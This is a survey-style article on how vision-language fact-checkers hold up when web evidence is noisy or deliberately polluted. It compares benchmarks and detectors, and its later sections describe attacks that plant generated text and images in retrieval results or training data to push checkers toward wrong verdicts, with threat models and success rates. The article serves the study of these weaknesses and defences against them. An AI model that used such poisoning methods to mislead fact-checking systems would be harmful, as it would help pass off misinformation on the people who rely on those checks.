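# Robustness of vision-language fact-checkers to noisy or deliberately polluted evidence

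## How a vision-language fact-checker uses evidence from the web

A vision-language fact-checker is a program that judges whether a photograph and its caption belong together. Most recent ones use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The program usually searches the web for pages that contain the same photograph and for pictures that fit the caption. It gives the results to the model, which labels the pair real or fake, often with a written reason. The verdict depends on these search results, which may be irrelevant, outdated, wrong or deliberately misleading. A fact-checker is robust if its verdicts stay accurate when it is given such material.

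The false claims at issue are mostly out-of-context claims, which pair an authentic image with a caption about a different event. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, rank this among the easiest and most common ways to make misinformation that combines media. They examined 9,255 real-world claims from a database of published fact-checks and found that about 20% involved an image.

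### One photograph through the pipeline

*Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each step with a genuine photograph falsely paired with a genuine caption. The caption places Nick Clegg, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, in Oldham with a parliamentary candidate and the party's deputy leader. The photograph shows Tim Henman, once Britain's top male tennis player, at the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha.

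The program first searches with the image. Most later systems use the method from *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021). Google's reverse image search returns up to 20 results and a list of names, places and things that Google associates with the picture. A crawler then opens each page, finds the picture and copies its caption and the page title. For the Henman photograph, this produces a BBC headline about Baltacha's funeral and a line that names Henman among the mourners.

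Next the program searches with the caption. Abdelnabi and colleagues send it to Google's image search and keep up to ten pictures. These may not come from the event itself, but they give an idea of what pictures on that subject usually look like. In the Clegg case, the search returned pictures unrelated to Henman or tennis. Some later systems also use the caption, or questions drawn from it, to find text.

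The two searches cross over on purpose. Text that the image search found goes up against the caption, and pictures that the caption search found go up against the image, so the program compares like with like. If $I$ is the image, $T$ the caption, $E_{text}(I)$ the text found through the image, $E_{img}(T)$ the pictures found through the caption and $M$ the detector, the verdict is

$$y = M(I,\; T,\; E_{text}(I),\; E_{img}(T)).$$

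Someone who can alter only what the search returns changes the last two terms and leaves the claim itself untouched.

A search can return dozens of items, and few of them may bear on the claim, so the fact-checker selects or weights the evidence before reaching a verdict. In *E2LVLM* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a VLM picks the one piece of text most relevant to the image and rewrites it as a coherent passage. Other systems keep everything and learn how much weight to give each item.

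Yan and colleagues obtained the verdict from SNIFFER, a detector that Qi, Yan and colleagues introduced in *SNIFFER* (2024). The detector identified the man in the picture as Henman, not any of the three politicians, and found no link between him and the retrieved pictures. It also found that the retrieved text concerned a funeral, while the caption concerned a political visit. It correctly classified the image as used in the wrong context. With polluted evidence added, the same detector accepted the caption. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, had accepted nearly the same caption when Qi and colleagues gave it the prompt they used for SNIFFER.

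### Why the image and the model's memory are not enough

Software that looks for edited pixels can't detect an out-of-context claim, because the picture is unedited. Checking the caption alone doesn't help either, since it may be a true sentence about another photograph. The remaining option is to check whether the picture and caption match, but a well-chosen picture can seem to fit the wrong caption. Qi and colleagues point out that pictures of public figures speaking at events are mostly similar close-ups, from which it is almost impossible to tell one event from another.

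People also struggle to spot false image-caption pairs without outside evidence. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) showed crowd workers 200 pairs and told them not to use a search engine. The workers recognised 96% of the real pairs but only 35% of the false ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues later gave workers 100 pairs from the same dataset, along with evidence their program had gathered. These workers recognised more of the false pairs (79.5%) but fewer of the real ones (82.3%). The two studies used different pairs and different workers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the evidence made people more suspicious in general as well as better informed.

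A VLM's internal knowledge is what it learned in training, as opposed to what it receives as evidence. That knowledge stops at some date, and news photographs often concern later events. The benefit of evidence on benchmarks depends on the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues reached 84.7% accuracy with evidence. On the same test set, CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, reached 66.1% when fine-tuned for the task and used without evidence. In *CMIE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gain for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, from 83% with internal knowledge alone to 85% with the titles of pages that carried the image.

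SNIFFER relies on evidence more than its small gain from web text suggests. Web text raised its accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.4%, but the version that scored 88.2% already received the names that Google attaches to the image, which Abdelnabi and colleagues count as evidence. Without names or web text, SNIFFER scored 83.1%. The benchmark probably also understates the need for search, because its news photographs come from a collection published in 2020, and a model trained later may well have seen the original stories in training. It could not have seen stories published after its training.

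### The systems that recur

Abdelnabi and colleagues built a detector, the Consistency-Checking Network (CCN), on their two searches. It compares the caption with the retrieved text, the image with the retrieved pictures, and the image with the caption. A small classifier turns the results into a probability that the image-caption pair is false. CCN produces no written answer, so it is not a VLM in the sense used here, but later studies keep it as a baseline and reuse its evidence.

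Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) built RED-DOT because, they argued, earlier detectors treated every search result as relevant. The system ranks results by similarity to the claim and learns to label each one relevant or irrelevant while it labels the claim itself. For examples of irrelevant evidence, it trains on items that belong to a similar but different claim. Like CCN, it gives a label without an explanation.

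SNIFFER starts from InstructBLIP, an open VLM from 2023, and trains it further in two stages. The first teaches it to name people and places instead of using generic terms such as "a man". The second teaches it to spot mismatches, using explanations that GPT-4 wrote. An internal check compares the image with the caption, an external check compares the caption with text from web pages that carry the image, and the language model then weighs the two results. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a user study in three countries, uses a chatbot that runs the same two checks.

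*LEMMA* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V without further training. The model makes a first judgement and decides whether it needs outside information. If it does, it writes search queries, a separate image search finds where the picture appeared before, and a filter removes irrelevant results. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system keeps the first judgement.

CMIE also uses its model, GPT-4o, without further training. The model first writes an explanation of why the picture and caption might belong together. It then scores each piece of evidence by how well it matches that explanation, and weaker matches count for less.

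All five are specialised detectors, trained or engineered for misinformation. The alternative is to give a general-purpose VLM only a prompt and the evidence. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 400 pairs in 2024, when SNIFFER got 86.8% right and GPT-4V got 75.5%. The gap had nearly closed a year later, when Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o step-by-step instructions and clean evidence and measured 87.3%, against 88.9% for SNIFFER. Both GPT-4V and GPT-4o are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

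### NewsCLIPpings and VERITE

Nearly all of these systems have been tested on NewsCLIPpings, a large set of synthetic mismatches. Luo and colleagues took captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post and used software to find a convincing wrong picture for each caption. The software compared the caption with other pictures or with their captions, or looked for the same person in another setting or the same kind of scene at another event. The caption and the wrong picture had to come from stories at least 30 days apart. Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a program that reads only captions can do no better than chance. The usual test set has 7,264 pairs.

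One weakness of the dataset is that a real caption may match a search result word for word, because the original article is often still online. Abdelnabi and colleagues removed such matches if they came from the same website as the claim, and the accuracy of an early version of CCN fell from 84.2% to 80.3%.

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) is smaller and closer to actual misinformation. It draws on 338 fact-checking articles by Snopes and Reuters and contains 338 true image-caption pairs, 338 "miscaptioned" pairs and 324 out-of-context pairs. The same group later collected web evidence for it as part of their work on RED-DOT. Yan and colleagues describe VERITE as a real-world benchmark, which is only partly right. The miscaptioned pairs join a photograph to the false claim that fact-checkers had examined, but the researchers created the out-of-context pairs by taking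 a true caption and finding a misleading picture for it on Google Images. The version that Yan and colleagues test has 662 claims, which equals the number of true and out-of-context pairs combined, so it leaves out the miscaptioned pairs, whose false claims had really circulated.

### How evidence goes bad

Web searches often find little or no usable text. Qi and colleagues report that fewer than 60% of their NewsCLIPpings items had any text from the image search, and on VERITE Yan and colleagues count 1,261 pieces of clean text for 662 claims, an average of fewer than two each. When text is missing, CMIE falls back on internal knowledge, while E2LVLM, from Wu and colleagues, has the model describe the picture and uses the description instead. The description can contain only what is visible in the picture, so it cannot reveal where the picture came from.

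Even when a search succeeds, much of what it returns may be irrelevant. In *RED-DOT*, Papadopoulos and colleagues call search results "potential evidence" at best, because they may neither support nor refute the claim. For example, a page can contain the right photograph but discuss something else.

Evidence about the wrong time or place is harder to recognise because so much of it matches the claim. One claim in the study by Yan and colleagues is that a photograph shows Marco Rubio, Ben Carson, Donald Trump and Ted Cruz at a debate on a Tuesday. A headline about anti-ISIS proposals at a Republican debate closely matches the claim's subject, but it does not establish whether the photograph comes from that evening.

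Some evidence is false by accident, as when a reporter gets a name wrong or a language model invents a detail that a website then prints. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 write about the British television channel BBC3, its text falsely stated that the channel focused mainly on political debates, although no one had asked for false information.

Finally, an attacker who wants a false caption to pass can plant evidence by publishing pages that repeat the caption and waiting for the search engine to index them. In 2021, Abdelnabi and colleagues saw no contradictory evidence in their data and left poisoned search results outside the scope of their work.

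Noisy evidence is irrelevant, incomplete or mismatched, but nobody intended it to mislead the checker. Polluted evidence is false or misleading material that an attacker, or an experimenter imitating one, adds to what the checker retrieves; some papers call it "contaminated". Accidental falsehoods count as noise by intent, but a model that reads one faces much the same problem as with a planted page. The distinction matters for defence because an attacker can write text to fit a chosen caption, whereas noise arises without regard to the claim. A filter that favours text close to the caption may therefore remove the noise and rank the pollution highest.

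### Measuring the verdicts

Suppose a fact-checker judges 200 claims, 100 fake and 100 real. The counts are invented.

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fake | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Actually real | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (70 + 90) / 200, or 80%.

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each class. For the fake class, precision is the share of items labelled fake that are fake (70 / 80, or 87.5%), and recall is the share of fake items that the checker labels fake (70 / 100, or 70%). For the real class, precision is 90 / 120, or 75%, and recall is 90%. This checker leans towards the "real" label. Its "fake" labels are fairly reliable, but it labels 30 fake items as real.

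F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is about 78% for the fake class and 82% for the real class. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a checker needs both to be high to get a high F1.

Many published tables list separate "accuracy" figures for fake and real items, but these figures are recall. In the SNIFFER study, the untuned InstructBLIP caught 4.6% of the fakes and recognised 90.3% of the real pairs, and its overall accuracy of 47.4% was about what guessing would achieve. However, a table in *CMIE*, by Li and colleagues, reports precision in the real and fake columns under the heading of accuracy.

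Attack success rate is the share of targeted cases where the checker gives the wrong output the attacker intended. Suppose a checker catches 70 of the 100 fakes in a set of 200 claims. An attacker plants evidence for 40 of those 70, and 14 of them now pass as real. The attack success rate is 14 / 40, or 35%. Accuracy over all 200 claims drops only from 80% to 73%, because the attacker left the other 160 alone, and recall of the fake class drops from 70% to 56%.

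## Measuring what ordinary bad retrieval costs

Web search reduces a fact-checker's accuracy somewhat even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Researchers have to measure this loss before they can tell how much damage an attack does, or they will attribute the search engine's failings to the attack.

### Four runs of the same model

The baseline takes four runs on the same claims, with the same model and the same prompt:

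- no evidence, so that the model sees only the image and caption (often called the closed-book condition);
- retrieved evidence, exactly as the search returned it;
- gold evidence, which human annotators selected as bearing on the claim;
- irrelevant evidence, drawn at random from what the search returned for other claims.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Gold minus none | How much the model gains from good evidence |
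| Retrieved minus none | Whether searching helps at all |
| Gold minus retrieved | How much accuracy imperfect search costs |
| None minus irrelevant | How much useless material distracts the model |

In an invented example, a model scores 75% with no evidence, 80% with retrieved evidence, 90% with gold evidence and 68% with irrelevant evidence. Gold evidence raises the score by 15 points, but retrieved evidence raises it by only 5. The other 10 points are lost partly because the search missed useful pages and partly because it returned useless ones. The run with irrelevant evidence helps to separate these causes. Useless pages alone lower the score by 7 points, so filtering them out might recover some of the loss without any improvement in the search. If the model had scored the same with irrelevant evidence as with none, a filter would have helped little.

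The irrelevant run should contain as many items as the retrieved one, and of similar length, because the amount of evidence may itself affect performance. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, tested a detector on LIAR-RAW, a text-only collection of fact-checked claims. The detector's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) was 0.61 on claims with 6 to 20 pieces of evidence and 0.43 on claims with more than 50. The claims in the two groups also differ, so this doesn't prove that the extra evidence caused the lower score.

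### TRUST-VL and irrelevant evidence

The group that built SNIFFER ran the irrelevant-evidence condition on a later detector, described in *TRUST-VL* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025). They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on about 198,000 worked examples of misinformation detection, some of them from NewsCLIPpings. The detector receives the text that the image search found and written descriptions of the pictures that the caption search found. On the NewsCLIPpings test set, the researchers replaced a growing share of this evidence with randomly chosen irrelevant items.

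| Share of evidence that is irrelevant | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.35% | 89.09% | 88.54% | 84.10% | 81.96% |

Accuracy fell by 6.25 points when three-quarters of the evidence was irrelevant, and Yan and colleagues describe the detector's predictions as reliable despite the noise. But when all the evidence was irrelevant, the error rate nearly doubled, from 9.65% to 18.04%, or about 610 more wrong verdicts on 7,264 pairs. Replacing the first half of the evidence with irrelevant items lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and replacing the second half lowered it by another 6.6. One likely reason is that search results repeat each other, so one or two relevant items are enough.

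A small drop like this may mean that the model filters out irrelevant material, or that it makes little use of any evidence. A run without evidence would show which is true, but Yan and colleagues do not report one. If TRUST-VL scored 82% with no evidence, good evidence would add about 8 points and irrelevant evidence would do no harm. If it scored 88%, good evidence would add about 2 points and irrelevant evidence would lower the score by 6. SNIFFER's 83.1% without names or web text makes a figure near 82% seem more likely, though the two detectors start from different models.

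Irrelevant evidence also pushes a detector toward the fake label in this task. Text taken at random from another claim describes a different event from the caption, and the same mismatch marks a false pair, so genuine pairs look false too. A detector that relied entirely on the retrieved text would therefore label everything fake and score 50%. TRUST-VL stayed well above that, so it must also draw on the image, the caption or its internal knowledge. Overall accuracy doesn't show how its extra errors were split between real and fake pairs. If recall of the fake class held steady, recall of the real class dropped by nearly 17 points.

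The prompt may have helped too. It includes an instruction not to nitpick over the evidence because some of it may be noisy, and a detector without that instruction might do worse.

### A shortcut in NewsCLIPpings

A detector could also stay accurate despite bad evidence because the benchmark is easy to solve in some other way. The similarity between image and caption is not enough alone, as the fine-tuned CLIP model's weak result without evidence showed, but similarity scores that include the evidence work much better. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings and 80.5% on VERITE for MUSE, a small classifier built on such similarity scores.

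The researchers attribute both results to the original articles, or near copies, that the search still finds. MUSE can identify a true caption by its similarity to these articles, without checking any facts.

To avoid the shortcut, Papadopoulos and colleagues built X-POSE, a balanced set of 5,704 posts from X (formerly Twitter). The labels come from Community Notes, which users write to correct each other's posts. MUSE scored 53.4% macro-F1 on the X-POSE test set, little better than guessing. A high score on NewsCLIPpings, with or without noise, is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on real posts.

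X-POSE also gives a rough idea of how much retrieved evidence helps once the shortcut is gone. TRENT, the detector the researchers designed for the dataset, scored 63.1% with evidence and 59.2% without it, a gain of about 4 points on 557 test posts. TRENT normally reads short excerpts that a VLM picks from each article. When the researchers gave it whole articles instead, using a different text encoder, it scored 58.9%, no better than with no evidence. Allowing evidence from social media and outlets with poor records for accuracy lowered the score by 1.8 points.

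One of TRENT's errors shows why sources matter. A post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the building in the photograph belongs to the University of Ottawa. The search found a partisan website that repeated the story, and TRENT accepted the post.

### Web search against supplied evidence

The benchmark *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full baseline for VLMs. It collects social media posts from Snopes fact-checks and asks models to label each one true, false or unproven. The test set has 1,268 posts. In the supplied-evidence condition, models receive the sources behind the Snopes verdict, which GPT-4o extracted from its articles. In the web-search condition, the researchers blocked the main fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the fact-check, so that no system could look up the answer.

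Only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was tested in all three conditions. For web search, it ran inside three larger systems: LEMMA, DEFAME, and the researchers' own AgentFact, which plans searches, filters the results and searches again if its confidence is low. The comparison is therefore between the model alone and the model as part of a larger system.

| GPT-4o-mini with the post, its image and ... | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
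|---|---|---|
| no evidence | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| web search through LEMMA | 42.1% | 39.9% |
| web search through DEFAME | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| web search through AgentFact | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| supplied evidence | 83.8% | 68.8% |

Even the best search system was 26 percentage points less accurate than a model given the evidence directly, without a search system. AgentFact still relied mainly on search. When Xu and colleagues turned off text search in an earlier version, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.3%, close to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with no evidence.

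Two older open models gained less from the supplied evidence. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 26.9% to 47.3% and Qwen2-VL-Chat from 30.3% to 40.8%, although Qwen's figures cover only the half of its answers that followed the required format. All three models were slightly more accurate when given the evidence without the image.

The 26-point gap probably overstates what better search could achieve. The writers at Snopes cited these sources to justify a verdict they had already reached, whereas a search engine has to find sources before the verdict is known. The score without evidence is also low because GPT-4o-mini seldom labelled a post false without a source to contradict it, which has little to do with what it knew. Given only the text of the post, it recognised 7.5% of the false posts, against 84.0% once it had evidence.

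Accuracy is a poor measure here. The published recall figures imply that about 64% of the test posts are false, so a program that called every post false would be more accurate than any of the three search systems, even though its macro-F1 would be only about 26%.

A correct label also doesn't prove that the evidence was useful. One post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. The photograph actually shows convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. AgentFact correctly labelled the post false, but the evidence it cited was a page of stock photos of death-row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign. Replacing that evidence with something irrelevant might well leave the verdict unchanged, and a noise test would then count the case as robust.

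### When retrieved evidence is worse than none

Text-only studies have compared these conditions on more benchmarks. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 open model, on four sets of written claims. AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with evidence from web pages, and SciFact pairs biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

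| | Retrieved minus none, 8B | Retrieved minus none, 70B | Gold minus retrieved, 8B | Gold minus retrieved, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

Gold evidence beat retrieved evidence by 14 to 22 points on every benchmark. Whether retrieved evidence beat no evidence depended on the benchmark. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence cut the smaller model's accuracy from 52.6% to 28.2%, which is worse than random guessing (34.9%). The search matched words, but the posts are full of slang and hashtags while the abstracts are formal. The search's top five results contained only about 6% of the relevant abstracts.

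The larger model's 20-point gain on ClimateFEVER should also be read cautiously, because without evidence the model had done no better than chance. Usmanova and colleagues found enough doubtful labels in these datasets to treat differences below about five points as noise.

Retrieved evidence can make even stronger models less accurate. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.0% right with no evidence, 38.1% with three retrieved passages and 87.3% with gold evidence. Compared with no evidence, it got 27 fewer claims right with the retrieved passages and four more with gold evidence. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, the scores were 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9%, so gold evidence added only one correct answer. These samples are small, but a loss of 27 correct answers on 63 claims is hard to attribute to chance.

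It is less clear that the retrieved passages misled the model. The prompts for Llama define "supports" to mean that the evidence confirms the claim, and they include a separate label for insufficient evidence. A model that follows such instructions should give up a correct answer when the passages are useless. If the prompt for Opus used the same definitions, much of the drop may be due to the model following instructions rather than being misled. A detector that can only answer "real" or "fake" cannot label the evidence insufficient, so the size of the drop may be different for image-caption pairs.

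The search was also weak, as the top five results of the word-matching method covered only about 13% of the gold evidence on AVeriTeC. When Opus could request a second round of searching, its accuracy on AVeriTeC rose to 47.6%, still far below the 81.0% it had reached with no evidence. On ClimateCheck, the second round made results slightly worse.

### Missing, irrelevant and altered sentences

The performance gap between gold and retrieved evidence combines the effects of several kinds of bad evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, separated them by damaging good evidence in controlled ways. This study is also text-only and uses 190 claims in each of four languages, with a professional fact-checking article as the gold evidence for each claim. GPT-4o-mini first removed any sentence from these articles that gave away the verdict.

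Shah then deleted sentences at random, deleted the sentences most similar to the claim, replaced sentences with unrelated ones, or altered details in the sentences most similar to the claim. Each kind of damage came in two strengths, 40% and 70%. These are the main published figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Evidence | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| Sentences replaced with unrelated ones (40%) | – | 66.8% |
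| Random sentences deleted (40%) | – | 49.5% |
| Key sentences deleted (40%) | 55.8% | – |
| Key sentences altered (40%) | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| Key sentences altered (70%) | 16.8% | 24.2% |

Altering the key sentences did far more harm than removing them. At the 40% setting in English, deletion lowered the score by 24 points and alteration by 58. The ranking was broadly the same across languages and for the other model in the study, Qwen 2.5 7B. Oddly, replacing sentences did less harm than deleting them, even though replacement also removes information. Perhaps the model is more likely to give a firm verdict when the article keeps its full length, but the study doesn't test this.

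Of the 190 English claims, 181 are labeled "refuted" and none is labeled "supported". Shah counts an answer as correct only if it is "refuted", so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The study's "accuracy" is therefore recall of the refuted class, and it can't show whether bad evidence makes a model reject true claims. Only 109 of the German claims are labeled "refuted", but the German score of 70.5% corresponds to 134 answers out of 190, so it must include other claims too. This makes the German column useful mainly for comparing kinds of damage.

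The scoring also treats two different responses as the same error: answering "not enough evidence" when the key sentences are missing, and answering "supported" when someone has altered them to fit the claim. Both answers fit the evidence provided, but a newsroom would much rather have the first, because it prompts a human to look again.

Shah also had two larger models grade the written explanations from 5 to 25. The graders judged how well each explanation used the evidence provided, without checking the claim. When the most heavily altered evidence replaced the gold evidence, Llama's accuracy on English claims fell from 80.0% to 16.8%, but the average grade from DeepSeek R1, one of the graders, fell only from 19 to 15.5. Shah concludes that automated grading may underestimate the damage. Another possibility is that many of the explanations were reasonable given what the altered articles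 contained.

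## Building a test with polluted evidence

Researchers first planted false evidence in text-only systems that check claims against Wikipedia. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used FEVER, a benchmark of about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles. A checker must label each claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers used Grover, a 2019 model that writes news articles, to generate ten articles for each claim, and added the text to the Wikipedia collection. On claims that were refuted or lacked enough information, the accuracy of KGAT, a fact-checker from 2020, fell from 70.8% to 29.0%. When the evidence included only one planted sentence, accuracy still fell to 34.1%.

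Planted sentences also push genuine ones off the list, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test for this effect, Du and colleagues put random Wikipedia sentences in the same places. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims then fell by 6.6 points, compared with 30.1 points for the planted text, so most of the drop came from the content of the planted sentences.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) did similar damage with far less text, adding two rewritten sentences per claim and leaving the original evidence in place. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. With only one added sentence, it fell to 44%.

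*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counted 53 attacks on fact-checkers, 13 of them on evidence. Most involved only text, and there was no common benchmark. Studies used different attackers, amounts of false material and ways of delivering it, and the measured drop in performance depends heavily on those choices.

### The test by Yan and colleagues

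Yan and colleagues brought this kind of test to photographs and captions. They kept the evidence from the real web searches and added generated text and images. GPT-4 wrote the text from the claim's caption. Each text was one of three kinds, picked at random: a short text about the main person or thing in the caption, one supporting the caption, or one refuting it. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, made versions of the claim's photograph with different backgrounds or camera angles.

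The main test covers 7,264 NewsCLIPpings pairs and 662 VERITE pairs. Generated items make up 52% of the texts and 50% of the images on NewsCLIPpings, and 61% of the texts and 50% of the images on VERITE. The share of generated texts is higher on VERITE because the real searches found so little. The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers added both kinds of pollution, with the change in percentage points.

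| Detector | NewsCLIPpings, clean | NewsCLIPpings, polluted | Change | VERITE, clean | VERITE, polluted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 84.28% | 71.78% | −12.50 | 67.25% | 55.92% | −11.33 |
| RED-DOT | 84.98% | 73.75% | −11.23 | 64.29% | 48.75% | −15.54 |
| SNIFFER | 88.85% | 76.42% | −12.43 | 73.69% | 59.41% | −14.28 |
| GPT-4o | 87.27% | 77.72% | −9.55 | 77.53% | 64.29% | −13.24 |

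With polluted evidence, SNIFFER gave about 900 more wrong verdicts on NewsCLIPpings. Its score was also lower than the 83.1% that Qi and colleagues measured without names or web text, so it would probably have done better with no search results. CCN still scored above the 66.1% that the fine-tuned CLIP model reached without evidence.

A program that accepted every pair would score 51.1% on VERITE. RED-DOT fell below that level, and CCN ended less than five points above it. VERITE has only 662 claims, so small differences between detectors mean little. GPT-4o lost one point less than SNIFFER, a difference of about seven claims. SNIFFER also lost 10.6 points on another set of English news and 7.4 on a set of German news, so the effect isn't limited to the two main benchmarks. All four detectors date from 2021 to 2024, and later models may react differently.

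### What the attacker can do

A test has to specify what the attacker can change. Abdelnabi and Fritz distinguish two aims, hiding evidence that would settle a claim and planting evidence that supports the wrong verdict. In their tests, hiding worked only if the attacker could replace the original text. Replacing it with sentences that left out the relevant facts lowered accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 29.9%, and most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". Planting rewritten sentences worked almost as well when the attacker could only add text. On the open web, an attacker can add text by publishing a page, but might have to break into a newspaper's website to replace existing text.

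Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add new material by publishing on open platforms but has no access to the detector or the genuine pages. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from text and images, assumes a stronger attacker who can also alter the pixels of retrieved images and the information attached to them. It runs every question under 16 conditions, which combine clean or polluted text with a clean image or one of seven kinds of polluted image. Because the questions are the same in every condition, differences in results can't come from some conditions having harder questions.

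The damage also depends on whether the attacker knows which claim the system will check. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) tested text-only question answering by adding false passages to a collection of one million Wikipedia passages. With the clean collection, the best of five models gave exactly the right answer to 62.3% of questions. Adding about 40,000 false passages written without knowledge of the questions lowered that to 48.1%. Adding about 10,000 passages aimed at the questions instead lowered it to 29.5%.

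Yan and colleagues wrote their text from the caption itself, so their test is realistic for a targeted attacker who wants one particular caption to pass, but less so for general pollution of the web. Even a targeted attacker may not know a claim's exact wording. In Du and colleagues' study, Grover copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases, and the checkers got those claims wrong more often.

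Finally, an attacker may pollute the evidence a system learns from instead of the evidence it reads when checking a claim. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) polluted only a text-only checker's training collection and tested the checker with clean evidence. The paper reports a relative loss of up to 46.9% in F1, from 0.280 to 0.148, or about 13 points. This loss measures how badly a system learns from polluted examples, so it isn't comparable with the losses in the table above.

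### Whether the false items oppose the true verdict

False evidence harms a detector only if it points towards the wrong verdict. A text that supports the caption should mislead the detector when the image-caption pair is fake and help it when the pair is real. A refuting text should do the reverse. Yan and colleagues chose at random whether each text would support the caption, refute it, or only describe someone or something in it, so some of their "polluted" texts favour the correct verdict. If the three types were equally common, about a third would favour it and a third would oppose it.

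The Nick Clegg example contains such a mixture. One generated text says Clegg campaigned in Oldham with the deputy leader, as the caption does. Another denies this and says he was in Luton that day. The third describes his work for the local candidate in Oldham. SNIFFER was given the denial and still accepted the caption. Its explanation described the evidence as about both Clegg and Tim Henman, the man in the photograph. It had apparently combined the genuine texts about Henman with the generated ones about Clegg and treated the result as a link between picture and caption.

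This suggests that a "refuting" text may be only weak evidence against the caption in an image-caption test. The detector is designed on the assumption that the search found the text through the photograph. A sentence denying that Clegg was in Oldham is still about Clegg, so it may make a picture of someone else look relevant. The generated images are also less random than the text. They resemble the claim's own photograph whether or not the caption is true, so they probably push the detector towards the "real" label in both cases.

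Random assignment probably understates the damage an attacker who wants the wrong verdict could do, since some of the text works against that aim. It may better imitate a web filling up with careless generated text, where nobody coordinates what each page claims. Yan and colleagues define their attacker as someone who wants a wrong verdict, which is closer to the first case.

Qazi and colleagues generated only opposing text, which supported false claims, refuted true ones, and removed the nuance from partly true ones. Such a design needs checking because a generator may not write what the researchers ask for. When Du and colleagues tried to make Grover argue against supported claims, KGAT's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.5%. They then wrote opposing claims by hand for 100 cases, and accuracy rose again, from 92% to 93%. Given the false statement that the singer Bessie Smith could not sing,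 Grover wrote that she was due to perform at a football game. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that KGAT resists pollution on true claims, since it faced little of it.

In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to test opposing evidence on image-caption pairs. They had GPT-4o write material that falsely supported or refuted the caption and inserted it into a list of five search results. In their main results, however, the accuracies with planted evidence are identical for all six systems to those in another table, which shows the effect of altering the claim's image without planting evidence. GPT-4o-mini, for example, falls from 83.3% to 64.4% in both. One table appears to repeat the other, so the separate effect of the planted evidence can't be determined from these results.

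### How many false items to add

A pollution rate can refer to the whole searchable collection or to the items that the model reads, and the two rates can differ widely. In the study by Du and colleagues, the Grover text made up about 16% of the documents available to the checkers but 62.5% of the sentences that KGAT's search selected. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, planted material made up at most 7.4% of a collection, but planted sentences took up to 35.2% of the places in the results.

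The share of added documents in a collection can misrepresent the size of the threat. Du and colleagues also added 74 million ordinary news documents that shared keywords with the claims, over 70 times as many as the Grover documents, and KGAT's accuracy fell by less than four points. The search retrieved sentences from the news documents much less often than from the Grover documents, and those it did retrieve were seldom written to contradict the evidence for a particular claim.

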